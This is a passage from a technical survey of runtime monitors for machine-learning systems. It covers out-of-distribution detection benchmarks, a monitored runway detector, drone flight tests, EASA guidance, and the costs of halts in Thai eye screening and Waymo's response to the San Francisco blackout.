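| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
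| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

Of these five methods, nearest neighbours did best on CIFAR-10 and ASH did worst. On near-OOD images for ImageNet, ASH did best, while nearest neighbours did worse than plain softmax confidence.

The researchers also ran a "full-spectrum" test, which adds blurred, restyled and resampled images of the familiar classes that the monitor should accept. On ImageNet, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 0.10, and that of softmax confidence fell from 0.76 to 0.61. The researchers regard this as a fault, since a person would still call a blurred dog a dog. It is less clearly a fault in a safety monitor, because the classifier's accuracy dropped to 54% in this test, so many of the rejected images were probably ones it misclassified.

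### Newer networks

By 2025, the ranking had changed again. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 ImageNet classifiers, many of them first trained on much larger image collections, on OpenOOD's five sets of unfamiliar images.

They also found why the Mahalanobis distance worked well on some networks and badly on others. On many networks, the lengths of the feature vectors vary far more than a Gaussian distribution allows, both within and between classes, so the shared covariance matrix fits none of the classes well. Suppose two equally common classes have variances of 1 and 9 on one feature, which makes the shared variance 5. An input 4 units from the mean of the narrow class would score 4²/1 = 16 with that class's own variance, but it scores only 4²/5 = 3.2 with the shared variance.

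The Mahalanobis monitor tended to give low scores to inputs with short feature vectors, whether or not the inputs were familiar. Even images of a single colour, which cause little activity in the network, got low scores. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with simple artificial images and counted a test as failed if the monitor let through at least 10% of the images. The monitor failed between 5 and 14 tests on each of three networks. Scaling every feature vector to length 1 before computing the means and covariance removed all these failures.

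The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method let through when it accepted 95% of familiar ones. Random guessing would let through 95%.

| Method | Average of 44 networks | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7 | 27.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9 | 25.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 19.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 21.1 |
| Mahalanobis with scaled features | 34.9 | 17.7 |
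| ASH (one version) | 90.7 | 91.0 |

The method that won on ImageNet in 2023 now performed close to chance. It let through 80% of the inputs it should have stopped, even on a ResNet-50, the same design as in the OpenOOD test but trained differently. The scaled Mahalanobis distance was the best method on 30 of the 44 networks, so there was still no method that was best on all of them.

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of score. On the best network, plain softmax confidence let through fewer unfamiliar images than the best method did on average across networks. Much of the difference between networks came from pretraining. For ConvNeXtV2-B, for example, pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K collection reduced the share of unfamiliar images that the scaled Mahalanobis distance let through from 37.5% to 21.0%.

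Near-OOD images remained difficult to detect. On the pretrained ConvNeXtV2-B, the same monitor let through 1.3% of the images from iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, but 46.9% of those from SSB-hard, a near-OOD set. The box scores of Yahiaoui and colleagues had a similar gap.

### From benchmark to safety device

A developer can't tell from such tables whether a monitor performs well enough to stop a car or an aircraft. The testers used whatever unfamiliar sets they could collect, and the ranking of methods depends on those sets. Müller and Hein note that most of the OpenOOD sets also contain some familiar images, and correctly accepting one counts as a miss. The categories in SSB-hard come from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on that collection has probably seen many of them. A sign that nobody had photographed before the system went into service would be a harder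 test.

Like the dataset pairs used to test diffusion models, the OpenOOD benchmark doesn't measure whether a monitor catches the classifier's errors. Its ResNet-50 misclassifies 24% of the familiar ImageNet photographs, and a monitor would have to accept all of those misclassified photographs to get a perfect score.

Most of the methods are for classifiers that give one label to a whole image. Cars and landing aircraft usually need object detectors, which also locate things in a scene. Dario and colleagues found very few methods for monitoring these detectors.

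### The wrong questions

A more basic objection to distance monitors is that the network may have discarded the features that would reveal an unfamiliar input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs. Its training doesn't require it to learn features that distinguish both animals from an aeroplane. If an aeroplane shares the features that distinguish dogs from cats, the classifier may confidently classify it as a dog, and the aeroplane's features may look ordinary for a dog.

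The researchers demonstrated this with a network trained to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

To find out how much information about an image's familiarity is lost in larger networks' features, researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a developer couldn't do in advance. They treated its remaining error, one minus its AUROC, as the minimum for any monitor that reads those features. For a near-OOD set, this error was still above 5% with the largest version of DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on internet-scale data. A non-linear monitor might get below this minimum by separating features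 that a linear classifier can't, but the best of the six methods they tried always did worse than the linear classifier.

Much of that gap came from irrelevant directions in feature space. When the researchers kept only the directions that best separated a particular unfamiliar set from familiar data, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But those directions made detection worse on other unfamiliar sets. The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to find the useful directions from familiar data alone, but it improved detection little or not at all on the stronger networks in this test.

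The paper makes a similar argument against uncertainty scores. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects and fit more than one label, so networks are uncertain about them even though the images are familiar. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Adding a class for "anything else" helps only if the developer anticipates the kinds of unfamiliar input the system will meet. Researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. Training a network to be uncertain on unfamiliar images reduced its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%.

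The best reply is that unusual features and unfamiliar inputs, though different, often go together. The dog test used a network with only three classes. A network that has learned a thousand classes, or has first trained on a much larger collection, keeps many more features, and Müller and Hein's results suggest that this helps a great deal. The critical paper agrees that broad pretraining generally improves detection. Overlapping features aren't always harmful either, since the network will probably label a blurred image of a cat correctly if its features look like those of other cats.

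This reply is convincing for networks with rich features and for inputs that differ clearly from the training data. It doesn't help with the dog that gets the label "cat" and whose features show no sign of the mistake. Whether a system is at risk depends on which information about the input its network has kept, as Audi's waypoint network and the misplaced coin showed.

### No detector for every unknown

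In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs given enough familiar examples. They start from a collection of possible situations, each with its own distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error in every situation as the number of examples grows.

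No algorithm can do this if the collection includes every possible situation. Some inputs may then come from either distribution, and the best decision about them depends on how common they are among the unfamiliar inputs, which can't be learned from the training data. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), also proves impossibility results for AUROC, which is computed across all thresholds, so the problem isn't only the choice of threshold.

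Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, a monitor may be unable to learn to tell them apart. Suppose that in one situation, familiar signs can have any brightness between 0 and 1. In another, their brightnesses fall only in a million narrow bands spread over that range, and unfamiliar signs fill the gaps. A thousand training examples would look much the same in both situations. A monitor that accepts the spaces between its examples would miss unfamiliar signs in the second situation, while one that rejects those spaces would raise constant false alarms in the first. More examples would settle this case, but there is always another with narrower bands. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that a lack of overlap alone can be insufficient for learning to detect unfamiliar inputs, even if the algorithm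 may use as many examples as each situation requires.

They also show that detection is possible under stronger assumptions. Suppose every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The monitor can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest, which is the nearest-neighbour method with k = 1. This monitor never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as the training examples fill the familiar region.

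Covering a feature space can take an impractical number of examples. If ten evenly spaced examples cover a line, the same spacing takes 100 examples for a square and ten billion for a ten-dimensional cube. Real features usually occupy a small part of their space, so they need fewer examples, but a few thousand images may still leave many familiar inputs without a close neighbour.

Fang and colleagues likewise found conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that developers should design different algorithms for different situations. Their theorems don't rule out a good monitor for a particular road or runway, but its developers have to assume something about which unfamiliar inputs may appear there. They can't check that assumption with familiar images alone, because a gap such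 as τ depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie.

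## A runway detector with three monitors

An aircraft that lands by camera has to find the runway in each image before it can work out its position. Dario and colleagues trained a small network for this task and added three monitors, one each for the operating conditions, the data and the model scope. They counted how many of the network's errors each monitor caught and how many correct outputs it rejected, which the benchmarks for distance monitors don't do.

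### The detector and its monitors

The network, YOLOv5-n, is a reduced version of a common object detector and draws a box around the runway. Its images come from LARD, a public set of landing scenes generated with Google Earth Studio. The ODD is mainly a cone of approach positions. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and at most 4 degrees to either side. The ODD also limits its roll, pitch and yaw. The researchers kept only the 7,868 of 12,212 training images that lay inside this cone. They used 22 runways for training and 5 others for validation. A random split of the images would have put near-identical views of the same runway in both groups.

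The three monitors run in series. The ODD check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the cone. The written ODD also requires clear daylight and good weather, but the dataset doesn't record the weather, so the check ignores weather. The OOD check measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its grey levels are) and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than a 1% cut-off learned from the training images. A box monitor then rejects detections whose last-layer activations fall outside the ranges recorded for correct detections.

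Dario and colleagues count the network as wrong on an image if it misses the runway or reports one where there is none. A detection counts as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least 70% of the total area the two boxes cover, which is stricter than the usual 50%.

### One justified rejection in four

The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The table gives the results as percentages of all images. The last two columns are not in the paper but follow from its figures. The share of images rejected is the sum of errors caught and correct outputs rejected. A random selection of that size would contain errors at the overall rate of 20.2%.

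| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Images rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD check | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 20.5 | 4.1 |
| OOD check | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.1 | 3.9 |
| Box monitor | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 40.8 | 8.2 |

Together, the monitors rejected 40.8% of the images. This caught almost half of the network's errors, but the network was wrong on only about one in four of the rejected images. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught errors on 8.2% of all images, compared with 9.7% for the monitors. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted.

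The box monitor caught nearly twice its random share, while the other two caught little more than theirs. Chance alone could explain those two small leads. In a test of this size, random rejection at the ODD check's rate would catch about 92 errors, with a standard deviation of 8, and the check caught about 102. The OOD check caught about 91 where random rejection would catch 85. For the box monitor the numbers are 88 and 47, a difference far too large for chance. (Images of one runway resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than this calculation suggests.)

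The ODD check did poorly because the network failed almost as often inside the cone (19.6% of images) as outside it (22.4%). Even a 1% cut-off at both ends of all four ranges should reject at most 8% of images that resemble the training data, but the OOD check rejected 19%. The new runways did look different from the 22 in training, but the network was about as accurate on the unusual-looking ones as on the rest.

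The three monitors together caught nearly as much error as the sum of their separate gains, but this doesn't show that each specialises in its own kind of error. Although Dario and colleagues see the result as evidence that the monitors complement each other, monitors that pick images independently would produce a similar total. Alone, the three missed 77%, 80% and 80% of the errors. If their misses were unrelated, together they would miss about 49% and catch 10.2 points of error, slightly more than the 9.7 they did catch.

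Some of the lost availability comes from how the test was built. About a fifth of the test images lay outside the cone, where the system is not supposed to operate, so an engineer might not count those rejections as a loss. An aircraft on a normal approach would stay inside the cone, and the ODD check would rarely interrupt it. The researchers also chose a basic OOD check to illustrate the principle. They nevertheless conclude that the monitored system's availability is too low for safety-critical use.

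### Brightness, blur, fog and noise

In a second experiment, they applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths to every test image. They left out the ODD check, because corrupting an image doesn't change the aircraft's recorded position. The table shows six of the fifteen conditions. The figures are again percentages of all images, and the shares rejected are calculated as before.

| Images | Network wrong | OOD check: rejected | OOD check: errors caught | Box monitor: rejected | Box monitor: errors caught |
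|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20.2 | 19.1 | 4.1 | 10.6 | 4.0 |
| Light fog | 24.2 | 40.0 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 5.0 |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6 | 19.4 | 6.0 | 17.0 | 6.2 |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1 | 100 | 42.1 | 21.0 | 9.4 |
| Strong brightness | 60.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 30.2 | 20.4 |
| Light noise | 31.9 | 99.8 | 31.9 | 15.3 | 3.9 |
| Strong noise | 81.6 | 100 | 81.6 | 13.2 | 4.7 |

In five of the fifteen conditions, the OOD check caught every error by rejecting every image. With light noise, it also caught every error, but it rejected nearly every image even though the network was right on 68% of them. Across all fifteen conditions, it caught 82% of the errors and rejected 71% of the correct outputs.

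Whether this is good behaviour depends on the corruption. Strong noise from a failing camera makes four outputs in five wrong, and the fault will probably persist, so the pilot should take over and discarding every image loses little. Light fog made the check reject too many images, doubling its rejections when the network's error rate rose only from 20.2% to 24.2%. The check rejected too few images under the medium frosted-glass blur, which nearly doubled the network's errors but hardly moved the four properties past their limits, so the share of images rejected stayed almost exactly the same.

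The box monitor did best on clean images but worse than random rejection on noisy ones. Under strong noise, it rejected 13.2% of images and caught 4.7 points of error, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught 10.8. This may be because the monitor checks the activations behind each detected runway, and a noisy image may produce no detection to check. Dario and colleagues recommend running the OOD check first and using the box monitor only on the images that pass, since anything that disturbs the network can also disturb a monitor that depends on it.

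### When hazards are rare

The runway network made so many errors that even random rejections were justified one time in five. No airline would fly with a network that inaccurate. With a more accurate network, a smaller share of alarms is justified, as happened with the sign reader.

Suppose a monitor flags 95% of hazardous inputs and 5% of safe ones, and one input in 1,000 is hazardous. Of 100,000 inputs, 100 are hazardous, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 safe inputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged inputs, or 1.9%, are hazardous. Flagging every hazardous input would raise this only to 2.0%. For half of the flagged inputs to be hazardous, the share of safe inputs flagged would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

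The three runway monitors are much less accurate than this. They caught 48% of errors and rejected 39% of correct outputs. If the network improved to one error in 1,000 images and those rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 800 would flag an actual error.

The number of images per landing makes this worse. At 140 knots, an aircraft crosses the 2.9 nautical miles of the approach cone in about 75 seconds. At ten images a second, a 5% false alarm rate produces about 38 false alarms per landing. A designer can require several alarms in a row before the system hands over control, which removes isolated false alarms. This helps less with an unusual but harmless runway, which is likely to trigger the monitor in image after image.

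### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

A better OOD detector would not necessarily solve the problem. Guérin and colleagues tested this by simulating a perfect one. They took classifiers for three sets of small images and paired each set with nine kinds of unfamiliar image: three with new classes, three with changed conditions (brightening, blur and pixelation) and three with deliberate alterations. With two network designs, this made 54 test scenarios. The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could make the simulated detector reject exactly those. They then counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught.

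It did best on new classes, where every rejection is justified because the classifier has no correct label for them. Its median recall there was still below 93%. It caught a smaller share of errors on the changed and deliberately altered images, and also rejected many that the classifier had labeled correctly.

A perfect OOD detector misses only the classifier's errors on familiar images. For example, a classifier with 94% accuracy on familiar images makes 600 errors on 10,000 of them, and 10,000 errors on 10,000 images of new classes. The detector rejects all the images of new classes, so it catches 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, or 94%. If the new classes are replaced by 10,000 brightened images on which the classifier is 55% accurate, the detector catches 4,500 of 5,100 errors, or 88%, but fewer than half of the images it rejects were misclassified.

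These figures depend heavily on the even mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, which is much more favourable to the detector than most real use. With 10,000 familiar images and 100 from new classes, the same perfect detector would catch 100 of 700 errors, or 14%. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most errors come from familiar ones, unless the network is extremely accurate on them.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including softmax confidence, the Mahalanobis distance and the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues. The results depended on whether they scored the monitors on finding unfamiliar images or on finding errors. The box monitor, for example, clearly had the highest recall for errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. Choosing a monitor by its OOD score can therefore lead to the wrong choice. Guérin and colleagues recommend grading monitors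 on errors, which takes no extra work in most tests because the images already have labels.

They also measured how leaving out misclassified training images affects a box monitor. Across the 54 scenarios, its average recall rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of justified rejections stayed at about 68%. The gain is small but consistent, and Dario and colleagues also left out misclassified images when they built their box monitor.

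### Training a monitor on errors

One can go further and train the monitor on the network's errors. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) did this for a person detector in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. They labelled about 64,000 photographs by whether the detector had found everyone in them. Their monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Two encoders turn these features into vectors of 64 numbers, and training makes the vectors point in similar directions when the detector has found everyone and in different directions when it has missed someone.

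The detector found 64.3% of the people in new photographs. When the monitor was set to a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs it accepted. With three OOD methods, including nearest neighbours, the figure was only about 65%, barely higher than with no monitor. Part of the new monitor's gain may come from rejecting crowded scenes, in which a detector is more likely to miss at least one person. Still, the OOD methods could have rejected those scenes too, and they didn't produce a similar gain.

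The trained monitor lost most of its advantage over nearest neighbours on unfamiliar material such as cartoons, paintings, tattoos and scenes in bad weather. The detector found an average of 34.2% of the people in the images that the trained monitor accepted, and 32.8% in those accepted using nearest neighbours. On sketches, the trained monitor did worse than nearest neighbours. It had learned to recognise the detector's mistakes on ordinary photographs, which only partly predicted the detector's mistakes on other images.

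### The case for precaution

Defenders of OOD monitoring can reply that an error rate measured in a test holds only for images like those in the test. If a detector is wrong on one test image in 10,000, but the test contained no fog, nobody knows its error rate in fog. The justification for having a monitor halt the system there is that nobody has evidence that the output is right, even if it often turns out to be.

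Aviation engineers rely on this reasoning. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the flight-software company Daedalean, calls a check that inputs fit the right distribution "an essential prerequisite" for any performance guarantee. Dario and colleagues call rejecting unfamiliar images a "precautionary principle" and consider its drawbacks acceptable for rare corruptions.

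The reply is convincing when nobody can count the errors beforehand. It also fits with Guérin and colleagues' advice, which is about grading a monitor when labelled images are available. But precaution doesn't justify the OOD check's performance on the 79 new runways. Those were clear, labelled images of the kind the system was built for, and the errors were easy to count. The check rejected almost a fifth of the images and caught hardly more errors than random rejection would have.

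Halting the network as a precaution also requires a fallback that is safer than the network. If the pilot can see the runway, handing over control does little harm. In dense fog the pilot may see no more than the camera does, and the aircraft then needs another landing aid or has to go around.

### Flight tests over mannequins

The ODD check did little for the runway detector, but a similar check was much more useful in real flights by the German Aerospace Center. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) consider an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing pad. A network is used to detect people in images from a downward-facing camera. In October 2022, the researchers flew a six-rotor drone twelve times over a test site near Cochstedt, with mannequins in place of people.

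They set the ODD from the available training data and engineering judgement:

| Condition | Limits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 20 to 50 metres | People look smaller from higher up |
| Speed | up to 10 metres per second | Fast flight can blur the image |
| Camera angle | within 10 degrees of vertical | People look different from the side |
| Area | the airfield | The background stays uniform |

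Several flights broke these limits on purpose. The drone flew at heights of 10 and 80 metres and at 15 metres per second, and on two flights the camera was tilted by 45 degrees. The researchers labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand. Across all flights, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. In images inside the ODD, it found 87% of the mannequins, and 96% of its detections were correct.

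The improvement is far larger than in the runway experiment, where the error rate was almost the same on both sides of the limits. An ODD check reduces errors only if its limits lie close to where the network starts to fail. A mannequin covers a quarter as many pixels from 80 metres as from 40, so it isn't surprising that height mattered here. The flights also went far beyond the limits, so the contrast is larger than it would be for an aircraft only slightly outside them. Torens and colleagues did not measure how many correct detections the check would reject, so its effect on availability is unknown.

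Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins without any alarm from this check. The researchers point out that the aircraft could hover for a few seconds and examine the pad many times, at up to 15 images a second. This helps with mistakes that vary from one image to the next, but the network may still miss a person in every image if their clothes blend in with the concrete.

The system also included an OOD check based on the same four image properties that Dario and colleagues later used. To imitate a damaged sensor, the researchers put three layers of transparent tape over the lens for the last flight. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed about the same, but the edge score was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any threshold between those values would perfectly separate images taken with and without the tape. However, the test covered only one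 flight and one strength of blur, and the frosted-glass result for the runway detector shows that blur can also leave such measurements nearly unchanged.

The monitors were not connected to the autopilot. In the proposed design, a warning light comes on when the monitor filters out an image, and a counter shows how many it has filtered out in the last 30 seconds. The pilot can always see the camera image and can abort the landing. Torens and colleagues leave open whether the network may resume once conditions return to the ODD. If a single violation disables it for the rest of the flight, brief violations will make it unavailable much of the time. If it may resume at once, control can switch repeatedly between the network and the fallback.

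### What European guidance asks for

EASA sets the safety rules for civil aviation in the European Union. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning lists objectives for companies that want approval for machine-learning systems, and Torens and colleagues quote the ones on monitoring. The system must be able to check that its inputs are within the boundaries in which its performance is guaranteed, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution", and that its outputs stay within set limits of performance and confidence. The requirements for the network itself must cover ODD monitoring and the detection of OOD inputs.

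Other objectives concern what happens after an alarm. The user must learn of unsafe operating conditions early enough to act. The company must also assess whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection and, if so, provide one. One way EASA expects companies to do this is by disabling the network's output and letting a conventional system take over.

The quoted objectives would apply to all three kinds of runway monitor, but none includes a limit on false alarms. According to Torens and colleagues, ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard for switching from a complex function to a simpler backup, gives only generic guidance on where to set the thresholds. A company could therefore install every required type of monitor and still have a system that wrongly rejects 31% of images, as the runway system did. An authority's decision on whether to approve such a system would depend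 on the wider safety assessment.

The concept paper is not binding. By its own description, it can be used until formal rules exist, but it is not "definitive or detailed guidance". EASA published its first proposal for such rules in November 2025, setting out general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

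How much of this applies to a landing system depends on the pilot's role. EASA distinguishes systems that assist a person (Level 1), systems that act under human oversight (Level 2) and systems that operate with little or no human intervention in real time (Level 3). Torens and colleagues place their person detector at Level 1, because the pilot looks at the image and decides. The 2025 proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A detector that guided an aircraft to the runway with nobody ready to take over would belong to Level 3, and its fallback could not be a pilot watching the same camera image. EASA first addressed Level 3 in a draft of its next concept paper, released for comment in June 2026.

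## What a halt costs: eye screening in Thailand and robotaxis in San Francisco

EASA's objectives require companies to plan for what happens after an alarm. Two systems in public use show how much can go wrong at that stage. An eye-screening tool that Google tested in Thai clinics rejected photographs of poor quality, and Waymo's robotaxis sometimes waited for a remote worker to confirm a decision. Neither developer describes its mechanism as an OOD detector, but in both cases a learned system declined to proceed.

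### Photographs the system rejected

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Half of those specialists work in Bangkok, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), an early test of Google's system on Thai images. Most patients live at least 100 kilometres from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise.

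Before the trial, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to an ophthalmologist. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that nurses emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks and usually got an answer one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent suspicious images by instant message and typically got a reply within days. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2020) reported that the whole process could take up to 10 weeks. Google's system was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes.

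Beede and colleagues visited 11 clinics over eight months to interview nurses and watch them use the system. The system graded a photograph for disease only if its quality was high enough, and it rejected more than a fifth of the images. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that blur or dark areas might hide parts of the eye that the system needs for a definite result. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

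At first, the system's fallback was to refer patients with rejected images to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and sometimes spent time retaking or editing it. Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, points out that these nurses already had too many patients and that the extra photographs made each visit longer.

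Slow internet connections added to the delay from each retake, because the new image also had to be uploaded. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, or two to three minutes for both eyes. One nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours of a day.

The researchers then changed the fallback so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected image with the patient's medical records before anyone decided on a referral. Patients no longer automatically had to travel after a rejection, although the change didn't reduce the number of rejected images. The specialist could often see enough in an imperfect photograph, or in the records, to decide whether the journey was worthwhile.

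### A stricter gate than the specialists'

Later trials suggest the system is good at grading the images it accepts. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites (*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, 2022). It detected 91.4% of cases of vision-threatening disease, while the retina specialists who checked the images detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without such disease.

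Rejections remained common in this trial, at 8% to 39% of images according to a 2026 review, Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. The range probably reflects differences between sites. The trial referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons that included disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images. Yuan and Lee (2022) warn in a commentary, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, that the local health system may not have enough specialists to see the referred patients. They also note that the trial implied, but did not prove, that faster results make patients more likely to attend.

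The best figures on the quality gate come from southern India, where the same system has screened more than 600,000 people. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, had ophthalmologists regrade a random sample of 4,537 images. The system had rejected 947 (20.9%), while the ophthalmologists judged only 596 (13.1%) ungradable.

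These totals imply that the system rejected at least 351 images that the ophthalmologists could grade, even if it also rejected all 596 that they couldn't. By the ophthalmologists' standard, at least 37% of its rejections were false alarms, and its false alarm rate on the 3,941 gradable images was at least 8.9%.

Because the Indian programme refers anyone with at least one ungradable eye, the share of patients affected can be larger than the share of images rejected. If the system rejects 20.9% of images and its decisions on a patient's two eyes are independent, it rejects at least one eye in 37% of patients (1 − 0.791²). If it always rejects both eyes or neither, it affects 20.9% of patients. The true figure is probably between the two, unless successful retakes lower it.

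The system rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger ones. Brant and colleagues suggest that cloudy eyes and pupils that don't open fully may explain the difference. A specialist's examination might help such patients when a retake in better light does not.

The developers chose this strictness to favour accurate grading on the images that pass, and Brant and colleagues say that each institution could in principle set the gate differently. Among gradable images, the system detected 97.0% of severe cases. It graded the four it missed as moderate, which still led to a referral, so every patient in the sample with severe disease was referred. Patients whose images were rejected also went to a specialist, so rejection was safe in this sense.

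A much looser gate also has risks. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a different system at a health centre in Moga, in northern India. Human graders considered 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, but the system rejected only four of these. It gave results for the other 46, including all 21 of the ungradable eyes that had cataracts. It also detected only 26.5% of cases of diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, though the study doesn't show that a stricter gate would have improved detection. A nurse who sees a result for nearly every eye has little reason to suspect that some results are unreliable.

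How strict the gate should be depends on the fallback. In the English studies that *Retinal Physician* describes, a positive result from the software sends the photograph to a human grader, so a false alarm takes some of the grader's time but the patient stays at home. The workload still matters. In one comparison of eight systems, the best would remove the need for a human grader in 77% of England's screenings, and the worst in 26%.

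Google has since licensed its model to partners in India and Thailand, who aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years, according to MobiHealthNews' *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand*. At the rejection rate that Brant and colleagues measured, those screenings would produce about 1.25 million rejections, even with only one photograph each.

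### Dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, a car may also send a remote worker a request to confirm its choice before it crosses. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and it says they worked well in smaller outages.

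That Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent the remote staff so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Police were directing traffic, and the city was urging residents to stay at home. Waymo paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

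The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but they don't show how useful the checks were. In its post, Waymo doesn't say how many requests the cars sent, how many cars stopped in traffic, how long they waited, or how often a remote worker told a car not to go. Without that last number, we can't tell whether the checks prevented any errors, though we know they caused delays.

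In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith criticises both the stops and the way Waymo handled the requests. Smith notes that the cars appeared to halt in intersections and in moving lanes. Under the industry standard, a Level 4 driving system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, without human help, while a Level 3 system can rely on a person to take over. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs to Level 3. Smith wants the standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition, since stopping is not safe everywhere.

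Smith suspects that companies also have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than staff can handle. Images from that day showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as an independent case. Smith wrote most of this before Waymo published its account, and offered two other possible explanations. The outage might have cut wireless communications, or the cars might have rejected every action remote staff suggested. Waymo's account supports the explanation that there were too many requests.

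Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power outages, so that they can cross dark signals "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans and expand its training for first responders, which had already reached more than 25,000 people. The software change should reduce requests in the next blackout, because dark signals are expected during a known outage. A flood or an earthquake could still cause a surge of requests for other reasons. With fewer checks, more also depends on the car's decisions at intersections where human drivers may not take turns properly.

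### Alarms that arrive together

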